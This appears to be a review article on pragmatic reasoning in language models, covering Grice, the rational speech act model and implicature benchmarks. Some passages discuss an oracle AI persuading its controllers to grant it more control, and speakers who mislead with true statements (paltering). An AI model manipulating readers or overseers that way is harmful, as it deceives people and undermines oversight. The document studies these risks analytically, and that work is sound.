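# Pragmatic reasoning about listeners in large language models

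## Background: implied meaning, listeners and language models

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan understands that she is not going. Her sentence does not mean that, but he infers it from his question, the assumption that she is answering it, and his knowledge that a party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing today, he would have taken the same answer to mean that she was going to work. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, is typical of pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes meaning.

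Alan has to work out why Barb chose those words, and Barb has to anticipate that he will hear them as a no. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now take both parts in conversations with people, but it is an open question how far they do what either person does. A model that can do what Alan does may not be able to do what Barb does. A further concern is that a system able to predict what a reader will conclude might choose its words to lead the reader to a conclusion that serves some other purpose.

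### Grice's account of implied meaning

The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that conversations are usually cooperative, at least to a degree. The participants recognise some shared purpose, or at least a direction they both accept, and each expects the other to contribute what it calls for at that point. He called this expectation the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations, his "maxims", under four headings. Speakers are expected to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), not to say what they believe false or lack evidence for (quality), to be relevant (relation), and to be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity, being brief and putting things in order (manner).

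The maxims serve mainly as premises in the theory, although they look like advice on good conversation. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. So the driver can conclude that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage may well be open and have petrol to sell.

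Listeners reason the same way when a speaker openly breaks a maxim. A teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and reports only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know more about the student and must realize that the reader wants to hear it. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down.

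Grice's definition sets three conditions for implying something: the listener can presume that the speaker is being cooperative, the remark fits that presumption only if the speaker believes some further thing, and the speaker thinks the listener can work this out. The third condition matters most here because it makes implying something depend on the speaker's prediction about the listener. On this account, Barb has implied that she will miss the party only if she expects Alan to be able to work that out.

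Grice required only that an argument could replace the listener's intuition. He did not claim that listeners consciously work through that argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people commonly recognise what someone meant automatically and without effort. A correct interpretation is therefore weak evidence about how the listener reached it, whether the listener is a person or a machine.

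### "Some" and "not all"

Experimenters often study scalar implicature, which depends on words that can be ordered by strength, such as "some" and "all". "Some students passed" is true even if every student passed, but listeners tend to infer that not all did, because a cooperative speaker who knew that all had passed would have said "all".

The speaker can take back the inference from "some" to "not all" without contradiction, as in "Some students passed; indeed, all of them did." Removing an implicature like this, through further words or context, is called cancellation. It separates what a speaker implied from what the sentence means, since adding that two students failed would contradict "all passed" rather than cancel it.

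The inference also depends on what the listener thinks the speaker knows. If Fred asks Gina, "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", and she replies "Some athletes smoke", he will probably conclude that she does not know whether the rest do. A listener who had memorised "some means not all" would wrongly take her to mean that some athletes do not smoke.

Some philosophers think memorisation explains more than Grice allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, from Wayne Davis and from Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, that many conversational implicatures rest on convention, meaning common practices that new speakers pick up from older ones, often without instruction. Conventions appear throughout written text, so a language model trained on text could reproduce them without considering any speaker's reasons. Cases like Gina's, where the context changes what a sensible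 listener would infer, are therefore more likely to show whether a model is reasoning about the speaker or repeating a convention than familiar examples of "some", which fit both explanations.

### What the listener knows

Implied meaning relies on shared knowledge. Grice's list of what a listener uses to work out an implicature includes the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. He adds that both parties must have all of these available and must know or assume that they do. This shared knowledge is usually called common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take to be mutually known or accepted. The philosophy reference depends on common ground, because a reader who did not know that such letters are supposed to discuss a candidate's philosophy might take it for mild praise.

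Speakers also fit what they say to what a particular listener knows and needs, which linguists call audience design. In another of Grice's examples, two adults are talking in front of a child, and one speaks obscurely so that the other adult will understand and the child will not. This is demanding because the speaker has to predict how two listeners will interpret the same words.

Both rely on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Barb uses some of this ability when she trusts Alan to see the connection between work and parties. People also use it for much besides language, such as guessing where someone will look for lost keys. A system might therefore do well on stories about people's beliefs and still choose its own words badly, or the reverse.

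A reference game tests this kind of reasoning in a form that an experimenter can score. A speaker describes one of several objects so that a listener can pick it out. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses a version with three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If the speaker says "blue", an idealised literal listener, who takes words at face value, cannot choose between the two blue objects. A pragmatic speaker, who chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, would have said "circle" for the blue circle, because that word fits nothing else. A pragmatic listener, who interprets words by reasoning about why the speaker chose them, can therefore infer that the speaker more likely means the blue square. The rational speech act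 (RSA) model expresses this reasoning in probabilities.

The game is simple because it fixes the objects, the vocabulary and the speaker's goal in advance, but this is also a weakness, since Barb could have said almost anything.

### How a language model is made

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large collection of text. They then usually train it on curated examples of requests with good responses, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. In a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rank the model's outputs, and developers use these judgements to steer the model towards the preferred outputs, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes. Typically, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgements, and then train the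 language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Each stage could plausibly teach a model something about listeners. The first stage uses a lot of text in which people choose words for other people, often followed by replies that show how those words were received. A model predicting Alan's reply to "I have to work" will do better if it registers that Barb has declined. Instruction tuning pairs requests that leave a good deal unsaid with responses that give the person what they wanted. Preference training goes further, because it trains the model to improve a reader's reaction to its responses.

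The usual form of RLHF rewards the model for high-scoring outputs and penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (Nguyen, 2023) shows that this pulls the model towards making each utterance's probability proportional to its probability under the original model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The original model supplies plausible things to say. Nguyen interprets the reward factor as an approximate listener, which estimates how likely the audience is to take the utterance as intended.

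Calling the reward model a listener is an interpretation, and the algebra holds whatever the terms are called. A rater who scores an answer reports how good it seemed, which may differ from what the rater came to believe after reading it. Nguyen also points out that the reward model can score an utterance against the intended meaning but cannot list the other meanings a listener might take from it. For example, it might give "some students passed" a low score as a report on an exam that everyone passed, but the score would not show that readers would think somebody had failed.

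In Nguyen's account, training in effect stores the results of this reasoning in the model, so the model need not repeat it each time. A tuned model could then produce words that suit a listener without predicting any listener's reaction while it writes, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what the stages of training contribute. The study tested 22 language models, including several families at successive points in training. Each test item gave two replies to the same remark that conveyed much the same content in different ways. For example, a man asked on a Friday whether he is going to the gym might admit that he has been slacking and needs to catch up, or might ask whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. The model had to explain what the speaker meant by each reply and why someone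 might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations against references that GPT-4o had written and three annotators had approved.

Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) averaged around 6 out of 10 after next-word training alone, and generally scored 8 or higher after preference training. Head-to-head comparisons mostly showed improvement with training too. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the grader preferred the instruction-tuned version's explanations to the original's 73% of the time. The exception was a 32-billion-parameter model that did slightly worse after instruction tuning, when its explanations were preferred to the earlier version's 43% of the time, and then improved sharply with preference training.

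So much of the ability seems to come from text alone. It is less clear how much the later stages add, since tuned models are also better at writing the kind of explanation a grader likes. Yu and colleagues used a prompt designed to get coherent answers from untuned models, and human ratings on a subset agreed fairly well with the grader's, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. The preference method they studied doesn't use a separate reward model, so the results bear only indirectly on Nguyen's proposal. The task also always puts the model in Alan's position, so it never has to choose a reply and predict how someone will take it.

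In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that Gricean theory rests on assumptions specific to humans that suit predictive systems poorly, and that the RSA framework fits better because it concerns optimisation. This is a reasonable objection to inferring humanlike intentions from a model's correct answers. It applies less to the narrower question of whether a model's choice of words depends on an estimate of what the listener will infer, which has an answer even if models intend nothing in Grice's sense.

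### Answers chosen for their effect

Researchers worried about manipulation by AI before ChatGPT existed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined "oracle AI", a hypothetical system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Such a system could still influence the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that a sufficiently knowledgeable and skilled oracle might trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. They deliberately assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system whose goal is to escape, so their paper is an argument about design and does not estimate what any real system would do.

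One of their remedies is to train an oracle to answer as if nobody will read what it says. At random, the system occasionally hides an answer from everyone and rewards the oracle for how well the answer matches what later happens. Answers that people read receive no reward, so the oracle has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

A small experiment in the same paper shows that such an oracle can still affect the outcomes it predicts. The researchers trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a world where published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from cases where its predictions were hidden, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the public cases because its forecasts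 changed the profits, although nothing in its training had rewarded it for influencing them.

Choosing an answer for its effect on a reader requires some prediction of what the reader will conclude, when that effect depends on what the reader comes to believe. Pragmatics studies this ability. Grice remarked that he had stated his maxims as though conversation were only for exchanging information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover influencing what others do. He also noted that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim may mislead.

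Speakers can also mislead by accident. Someone who does not realise that "some" suggests "not all" may tell a parent that some students passed when all of them did, leaving the parent to believe that some failed. Another speaker might choose the same words in order to create that false belief, but only this second speaker has to predict what the parent will infer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregators as "very weak manipulative Oracles", because they deliver stories that reinforce what their users already think. A program could learn to do this by repeating whatever got clicks before, without representing anyone's beliefs. Preference training could similarly lead a language model to favour phrasings that convinced earlier raters. Whether that would count as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent, but it would not by itself show that the model anticipates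 how its current reader will respond.

One way to separate these cases is to change the listener but keep the facts the same. Suppose the parent has already seen the full list of results. The accidental misleader will still say that some students passed, while the deliberate one, expecting that statement not to mislead the parent, has a reason to try something else.

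## The theory: speakers who reason about listeners

To distinguish the careless speaker of "some students passed" from the calculating one, we need a precise account of where a speaker uses a prediction about the listener when choosing words. The RSA model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, provides one. It is small enough to work through by hand, and adding one term turns its helpful speaker into one who wants the listener to hold a particular belief, true or not.

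### The three steps

The model starts with the literal listener, who begins with a prior probability for each possible state of the world. On hearing an utterance, this listener rules out the states in which it would be false and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

Here s is a state, P(s) is its prior probability and u is an utterance. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

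The pragmatic speaker knows the true state. She scores each utterance by the probability that the literal listener would give to that state after hearing it. Her score, or utility, is the logarithm of this probability, minus a cost for utterances that take more effort:

U(u; s) = ln L₀(s | u) − cost(u)

She does not always choose the utterance with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by raising the number e to the power of each score and rescaling:

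S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u; s))

The parameter α sets how rational the speaker is. When α is 0, she picks utterances at random, and as it rises, she picks the best one more and more reliably. When α is 1 and the cost term is zero, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so she uses each utterance in proportion to the probability the literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it.

Finally, the pragmatic listener works backwards from the utterance by Bayes' rule. For each state, this listener multiplies the chance that the speaker would have said those words by the prior probability of the state:

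L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

Suppose that in the game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the speaker is equally likely to mean any of the objects, her rationality is 1 and utterance costs are zero. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. On hearing "circle", the literal listener gives the blue circle a probability of 1. A speaker who means the blue circle chooses between the two words in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "blue" 1/3 of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time and "square" half the time, because each word leaves two candidates.

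The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares how likely the speaker is to say it when she means the square (1/2) and when she means the circle (1/3). Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4, which Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) also give for this game in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*. The listener's preference for the square is mild because the speaker only slightly favors more informative words. At a rationality of 4, she would say "blue" for the circle only once in 17 times, and the listener would be 89% sure of the square.

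People seem to play the speaker's part better than the listener's. Franke and colleagues had 302 people play text versions of this game, and participants chose the best option more often as speakers than as listeners. The gap was wider in Qing and Franke's earlier experiment, which used pictures. Speakers picked the unambiguous word 88% of the time, while listeners split almost evenly between the two candidates.

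### A speaker who wants a particular belief

Changing the utility changes the kind of speaker the model describes. *Assertion and Belief*, for example, *Assertion and Belief* (2026) being a study of language models, keeps the literal listener but lets the norms of different speech acts decide what a speaker may say, since someone who reads a sentence aloud is not asserting it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, instead gave the speaker a persuasive goal, meaning an aim that the listener come to hold a chosen belief, whether or not it is true. Their speaker's utility has two parts:

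U(u; s, g) = ln L₀(s | u) + β × ln L₀(g | u)

The first part rewards the speaker for leading the listener to the true state s, and the second for leading the listener to the desired belief g. The parameter β sets how much she cares about the second part, and when β is zero, she is the ordinary informative speaker. Both parts reward the same words if the desired belief is true, but they conflict if it is false.

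Suppose everyone in a class passed an exam, and a tutor who sells resit lessons wants a parent to believe that some students failed. The tutor can say "all passed" or "some passed". The parent initially thinks it equally likely that all passed and that only some did. Rationality and β are both 1, and neither sentence is penalised for the effort of saying it. The calculation needs a small error term, so that a false sentence counts for 0.01 instead of 0. Without it, "all passed" would give the desired belief a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

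After "some passed", which is true either way, the literal listener still assigns 50% to each state. After "all passed", the listener assigns 99% to the true state, that all passed, and 1% to some having failed. An informative speaker weighs 0.5 for "some" against 0.99 for "all", so it says "some" about a third of the time. The tutor adds the logarithms of the listener's two probabilities for each sentence, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "some" and 0.99 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0098 for "all", so the tutor says "some" 96% of the time.

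How much this misleads the parent depends on what kind of speaker the parent thinks the tutor is. The last column of the table shows the belief of a pragmatic listener who expects the speaker in that row.

| Speaker | Says "some" when all passed | Says "some" when only some passed | Listener's belief in "not all" after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 33.6% | 98.1% | 74.5% |
| Wants "not all" believed | 96.2% | 99.96% | 51.0% |

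A trusting parent, who expects the tutor to be informative, ends up about 75% sure of something false. A parent who knows about the resit lessons realises that the tutor would say "some" almost regardless of the results, so this parent learns almost nothing from it and stays at 51%.

The tutor and the informative speaker use the same model of the listener. Both know that "all passed" would reveal the truth and "some passed" would not, and they differ only in what they want. So, at least in this case, a speaker who can predict a listener well enough to be clear also knows enough to mislead. Evidence that a language model can predict its reader well therefore doesn't show how it will use that ability.

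The tutor's sentence is also true. *When intents to educate can misinform* calls deceiving through true statements "paltering" and notes that it can persuade better than a lie and is easier to deny afterwards. Checking whether each statement is true would not detect paltering.

### The Stick Contest

A listener who suspects a motive can even move away from the conclusion the speaker wanted. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, who gives circumstantial evidence. The testimony points weakly towards guilt, but a juror may reason that a prosecutor with anything better would have used it, and lean towards innocence. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett and colleagues designed a game, the Stick Contest, to test whether the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker.

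Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant earns a reward if a judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other earns it if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant may reveal one stick but cannot lie about its length, and the judge knows what both of them want. Taken at face value, a six-inch stick is slight evidence that the sticks are long. But if the contestant arguing for "longer" chose it because it was the longest available, none of the other four is longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five.

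The analysis covered 723 participants, who first considered the contestants' choices. They looked at an example set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which stick each contestant would show first. They then acted as judges, saw a single stick and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant undecided. About two-thirds of them, 485 people, had expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. When they saw a weak stick, one inch from the midpoint, their average belief in that contestant's side was 34.7, so the evidence backfired. Among the other 238 participants, the same evidence left the average at 50.1, almost exactly undecided.

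This is what the model predicts if the first group was reasoning about a motivated speaker and the second was taking the stick at face value. The researchers also compared how well several models fitted the judgements. A version of RSA that took each person's stated expectations into account, with an estimated β of 2.26, fitted best, but its lead was small relative to the uncertainty. The closest rival did not include a speaker, and assumed only that people treat evidence as counting against a claim when it falls below some minimum strength. The link between expectations and judgements is better evidence for the pragmatic account than the comparison of fits, because the rival model does not predict it.

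The experiment measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some participants may have put less effort into both halves of the task, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. Everyone also played the contestant's role first, which could have prompted them to think about motives when they became judges.

### Does the literal listener belong in the theory?

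The tutor expects "some passed" to leave the parent at 50%, but a trusting parent goes to 75%. The tutor's prediction leaves out the implicature that does the most to mislead the parent. In this version of the model, the tutor avoids "all" because it would reveal the truth, and creates the false belief without foreseeing it.

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, raise a general form of this problem. Grice's speaker expects the listener to assume that she is following the maxims and to reason from there, whereas a speaker who models a literal listener expects no such reasoning. Unger and Buschmeier say it is unclear how a literal listener usefully fits into Grice's scheme, and that the "pragmatic speaker" of *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* is really a "naive speaker". They accept modeling the listener as literal in a reference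 game with a handful of words, where literal meaning is all there is, but not in ordinary conversation.

Relevance theory, developed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, holds that listeners start with the interpretation that comes to mind most easily and stop there if it is relevant enough. In one example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. Peter already has coffee in mind because he has just offered it, so he first thinks of coffee as an energising drink and concludes that Mary doesn't want any. On this view, Mary has to predict what will occur to Peter most readily. Peter also doesn't work out a purely literal meaning first. Similarly, someone who declines supper by saying "I've eaten" means that she has eaten a proper meal this evening, and the listener has to fill that in before the sentence can explain the refusal.

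Defenders of RSA can accept much of this. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, call the literal listener a "dummy component" that gets the reasoning started, and say that real listeners are more likely to be pragmatic. The natural repair is to add a level, so that the speaker reasons about the trusting pragmatic listener instead of the literal one. In the exam example, when everyone passed, an informative speaker then says "some" about 21% of the time, down from 34%, because she sees that it would mislead. A tutor who reasons this way still prefers "some", but now expects the parent to become 75% confident of something false. The tutor therefore meets Grice's requirement that a speaker expect the listener to work out what she implied.

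The model still needs someone to list the possible meanings and utterances in advance, so the extra level doesn't answer the complaint about "I've eaten". But it does show that predicting a listener can take more or less foresight. Withholding a sentence that would reveal the truth takes less foresight than choosing a true sentence to suggest a false conclusion.

### What manipulation with foresight would require

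Manipulation with foresight would take four capacities, only some of which the equations describe.

The speaker has to predict what a listener will infer. The tutor, for example, has to know that "some passed" suggests that others failed. A person or a language model can show this ability by answering questions about what someone would conclude from a remark, without having to choose what to say.

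The speaker also has to use that prediction to choose words. A tutor might explain the implicature correctly when asked and still say "some" out of habit. *When intents to educate can misinform* uses the term "inadvertent paltering" for misleading someone without wanting to or noticing. Changing the listener while keeping the facts the same shows whether a prediction guides the speaker's choice of words.

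The speaker then has to fit the prediction to this particular listener, and find out whatever they don't yet know about that listener. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) models strategic speakers whose lies have to get past what the audience already knows. It suggests that this is why propagandists rarely invent a story outright, and more often amplify and distort pieces of existing information. In the basic RSA model, the speaker already knows the listener's prior beliefs, but a real tutor might first have to ask, casually, whether the results have arrived. Using a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them is called planning theory of mind, and the persuasion game MindGames tests language models for it.

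Finally, the speaker has to pursue a goal the listener does not share and allow for the listener's suspicion. Representing such a goal takes only a β above zero and a false target, but allowing for suspicion is harder. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) discusses a flight attendant who, asked under cross-examination whether she falsified an incident report, replies that a colleague once "corrected" one. A listener who assumes she is cooperating takes this as a truthful denial, while a warier listener understands the same denial but withholds belief, because the answer deflects the question and she may have to retract it later.

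The wary listener still understands the implicature. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* makes the same point about lies, that hearers who recognise a lie still grasp what it implied. The RSA listener's single probability doesn't separate understanding what was implied from believing it, so the parent who stays at 51% may know exactly what the tutor was hinting at.

A speaker who expects suspicion has reason to hide their motive. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the most strategic speaker in a hostile exchange may look cooperative, because that earns credibility. Barnett and colleagues similarly suggest that a contestant in their game might hold back the longest stick to seem impartial if the judge were unsure what the contestant wanted.

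Models of deception often leave out the listener's suspicion. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) estimates the effects of deceptive statements on a "naïve" listener, who assigns a fixed high probability to whatever the speaker asserts. This is a reasonable way to measure harm to trusting people, but a speaker can deceive such a listener without allowing for suspicion. Suspicion does not always protect listeners. In *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, Madhyastha (2026) extended RSA to readers who can reason about a speaker only to a limited depth. Early results suggest that a little such reasoning can leave a reader more exposed to some false claims than none.

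A good teacher needs most of the same abilities as a manipulator. She predicts how a pupil will interpret an explanation, chooses her words accordingly, and asks questions to find out what the pupil already believes. She may also have to win over a pupil who distrusts her. The manipulator differs mainly in his goal, so the goal is worth testing separately from the skill.

### Fitting the model without doing the reasoning

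A speaker's behaviour can match the RSA equations even if the speaker never thinks about a listener, as Degen and colleagues explicitly note. RSA is what the vision scientist David Marr called a computational-level theory, which describes what a system computes but leaves open how. According to the theory, speakers use words in proportions that reflect how informative the words would be to a listener. A speaker may have stored those proportions earlier, or may reach them by a procedure that doesn't model a listener.

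People often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. The basic model, in which every word is simply true or false of each object, gives no reason for the extra word. Degen and colleagues revised the model so that words could fit objects more or less well and a listener might be unsure which pin counts as small. The colour word then adds useful information, and the revised model accounts for when people include it. This pattern is consistent with consideration for the listener, but the researchers do not conclude that this is the cause, because the pattern could also come from whatever makes a colour word easy to produce.

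*Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) describes a speaker of this kind, a neural network trained to give informative descriptions without working out, as it speaks, how a listener would interpret each alternative. Storing the results of reasoning for later use is called amortisation, and the paper suggests that people may acquire "habits of speech" in this way too. Preference training has the same structure in Nguyen's account, where a language model learns the judgements of a reward model.

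*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) proves that the back-and-forth between RSA's speaker and listener is equivalent to a known optimisation procedure that trades the usefulness of communication against the effort it takes. Any process that improves this balance, including training on many conversations, might therefore produce similar behaviour without anyone in it reasoning about anyone else.

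Experiments on people show that a good fit can be misleading. Frank and Goodman's original study reported a correlation of 0.99 between the model's predictions and listeners' judgements. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that pragmatic reasoning could single out an object in only about 17% of its trials. In the rest, either the words alone identified the object or reasoning could not. In their new experiments, RSA did no better than a model of a literal listener who also favoured visually prominent objects.

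Even on ambiguous trials, people can answer correctly without reasoning in the way the theory assumes. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, repeated a reference game with pictures of monsters and robots in hats, then asked participants to explain their choices. On the easier of the two kinds of ambiguous trial, participants gave a reason other than the one the theory assumes for 27.5% of the correct answers. The most common was resemblance, as when some participants picked the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message. These explanations almost disappeared when the researchers switched to plain coloured shapes.

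The choice of game also matters, because some implicatures require less reasoning than others. A speaker who picks at random among true sentences would say "some passed" half the time if everyone passed, and every time if only some did. A listener who expects such a speaker and hears "some passed" would be 67% sure that not everyone did. Expecting a helpful speaker raises that only to about 75%. In the game with the blue square, by contrast, a random speaker would say "blue" half the time for either blue object, so the word would favour neither. Only a listener who assumes the speaker is trying to be understood has a reason to prefer the square.

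Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, review how people handle these two kinds of problem. By the highest estimate, about 40% of participants show the more demanding reasoning. In their own experiment, people chose the intended object on 69.7% of the easier trials and 59.0% of the harder ones, and they improved with practice. The researchers explain this with a simulated player that learns from success and failure which of several strategies to use, ranging from literal matching to more complex reasoning. It predicted people's choices better than a mixture of RSA listeners. People who persisted longer with impossible anagrams also did better at the game, which fits the idea that many people can reason about the speaker but do so only when it seems worth the effort.

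Language models raise the same problem, since they can pick up conventions from text. Attaching RSA calculations to a language model from outside, as some researchers do, does not help, because the added program then does the reasoning about listeners. Unfamiliar cases should be more informative. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* suggests that people may need to reason in new settings but rely on stored results for conventional expressions, which could explain why reasoning ability predicts success on some pragmatic tasks and not others. A speaker with only a stored habit should do well with "some" and "all" but badly with a newly invented vocabulary, while a speaker who works out what the listener will infer should cope with both. However, a habit formed over enough varied games might also carry over to a new one.

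## Tests of understanding what a speaker implied

Researchers usually test a language model's pragmatics by putting it in the listener's place. The model reads a short exchange and picks out what the speaker meant. A right answer may only reflect a learned convention, so the more informative studies changed the context, removed it, or examined the wrong answers.

### The first tests

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges in which someone answers a question with an indirect yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies that he has to work. The researchers ended each exchange once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and marked a model correct if it gave the right ending the higher probability. They used six wordings of the prompt. Guessing would score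 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

Models that had only learned to predict text did little better than guessing. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%. Instruction tuning made a large difference only when each training example came with its own instruction. An early OpenAI model trained this way scored 72.3%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%. Flan-T5, whose developers had written a single instruction for each whole set of examples, scored 60.8%. GPT-4 matched the average person, scoring 86.5%, when it was prompted to write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought).

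OpenAI had not published its training methods, so the researchers could not be certain that instruction tuning made the difference. Two Cohere models give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in this tuning. Without an example in the prompt, the tuned model scored 60.2% and the untuned one 58.5%. With one solved example, they scored 72.8% and 63.0%. The tuned model seems to have learned from the example what form the answer should take, and probably nothing about implicature, since examples with random answers worked just as well. A low score can therefore also mean that a model misunderstood the task.

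Ruis and colleagues also picked out 47 exchanges that relied on expressions with much the same implication in any context, such as "some", and 94 that depended on context, such as declining a nightcap by mentioning an early start. Both people and GPT-4 did worse on the context-dependent exchanges, GPT-4 by a wide margin. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from the conventional expressions, and the two models scored about the same on the context-dependent exchanges. This is what one would expect if remembered conventions accounted for part of GPT-4's score.

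*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) examines mistakes more closely. The study compared seven models with 374 people on multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, white lies, indirect requests and other indirect meanings. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" One option is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and another, the literal reading, is that she wants to know his plans. The other options are only loosely connected to the story, for example that she wants him to bring his friends over.

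When the best models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the literal answer, as people did. The models had apparently understood the words but missed the implication. They did worst on humour, irony and remarks that openly break one of Grice's maxims, where the speaker does something unexpected.

The researchers then removed the stories and left only the remarks. For both people and models, performance fell most on irony and least on metaphors and indirect requests, some of which are conventional enough to understand on their own. This suggests that the models were using the context where people use it. However, when the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. They may have been relying on which words appeared in a story and making little use of who did what. Nobody tested people on the shuffled stories,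 so it is unclear how much their performance would have fallen.

### When the ability appears in training

Newer untuned models have done better than the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues, whose comparison of training stages was discussed earlier, repeated the yes-or-no test with newer models trained only to predict text. Scores ranged from 63.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.5% for one with 32 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.7%, well above GPT-3, which is 25 times its size.

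The exchanges come from a dataset published in 2020, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. But Yu and colleagues also found considerable ability in untuned models on a new test they wrote themselves. On that test, the amount of training text seems to matter as well as model size. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion words and word fragments, averaged 6.48 out of 10. An OLMo model four times as large, trained on about 4 trillion, averaged 6.13. The developers also used different texts, so quantity may not fully explain the difference.

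When a model's explanation beat the one from an earlier stage of training, the grader recorded why. Instruction-tuned models won mainly because they identified what the speaker was trying to achieve. Preference training strengthened this, and more of the wins also came from noticing social roles and politeness, though the grader's tastes may again explain part of this.

### Taking an implication back

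Cancellation tests whether a listener can drop or weaken a first interpretation, as well as form one. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) built a test called ImplicatureX on this idea in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*. In their leading example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with. Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. She then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, which leaves Bo little reason to go.

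ImplicatureX has 271 items of four types. They include 46 uses of "some" from recorded telephone conversations and 31 passages from the *Wall Street Journal* in which readers have to supply a link between sentences. Another 144 are short constructed dialogues from earlier tests, mostly a question and a reply. The last 50 are longer excerpts from the telephone conversations. The researchers wrote most of the cancelling remarks, and trained linguists checked the items.

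Each model read an exchange and a statement of what it implied, and answered "true" or "false". The researchers scored the answers in three ways:

- **Recognition:** the model gives "true" a higher probability than "false".
- **Cancellation:** the probability of "true" falls, by any amount, when the cancelling remark follows.
- **Belief update:** the model passes both tests on the same item.

For comparison, 90 people rated on a seven-point scale how likely the implied statements were. The table gives recognition scores for people and for two of the larger models, GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The "statement alone" columns come from a control in which the models never saw the conversation.

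| Type of item | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, statement alone | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3, statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 100% | 83% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Newspaper passages | 90% | 84% | 45% | 94% | 71% |
| Constructed dialogues | 91% | 81% | 44% | 77% | 88% |
| Telephone conversations | 78% | 44% | 20% | 60% | 64% |

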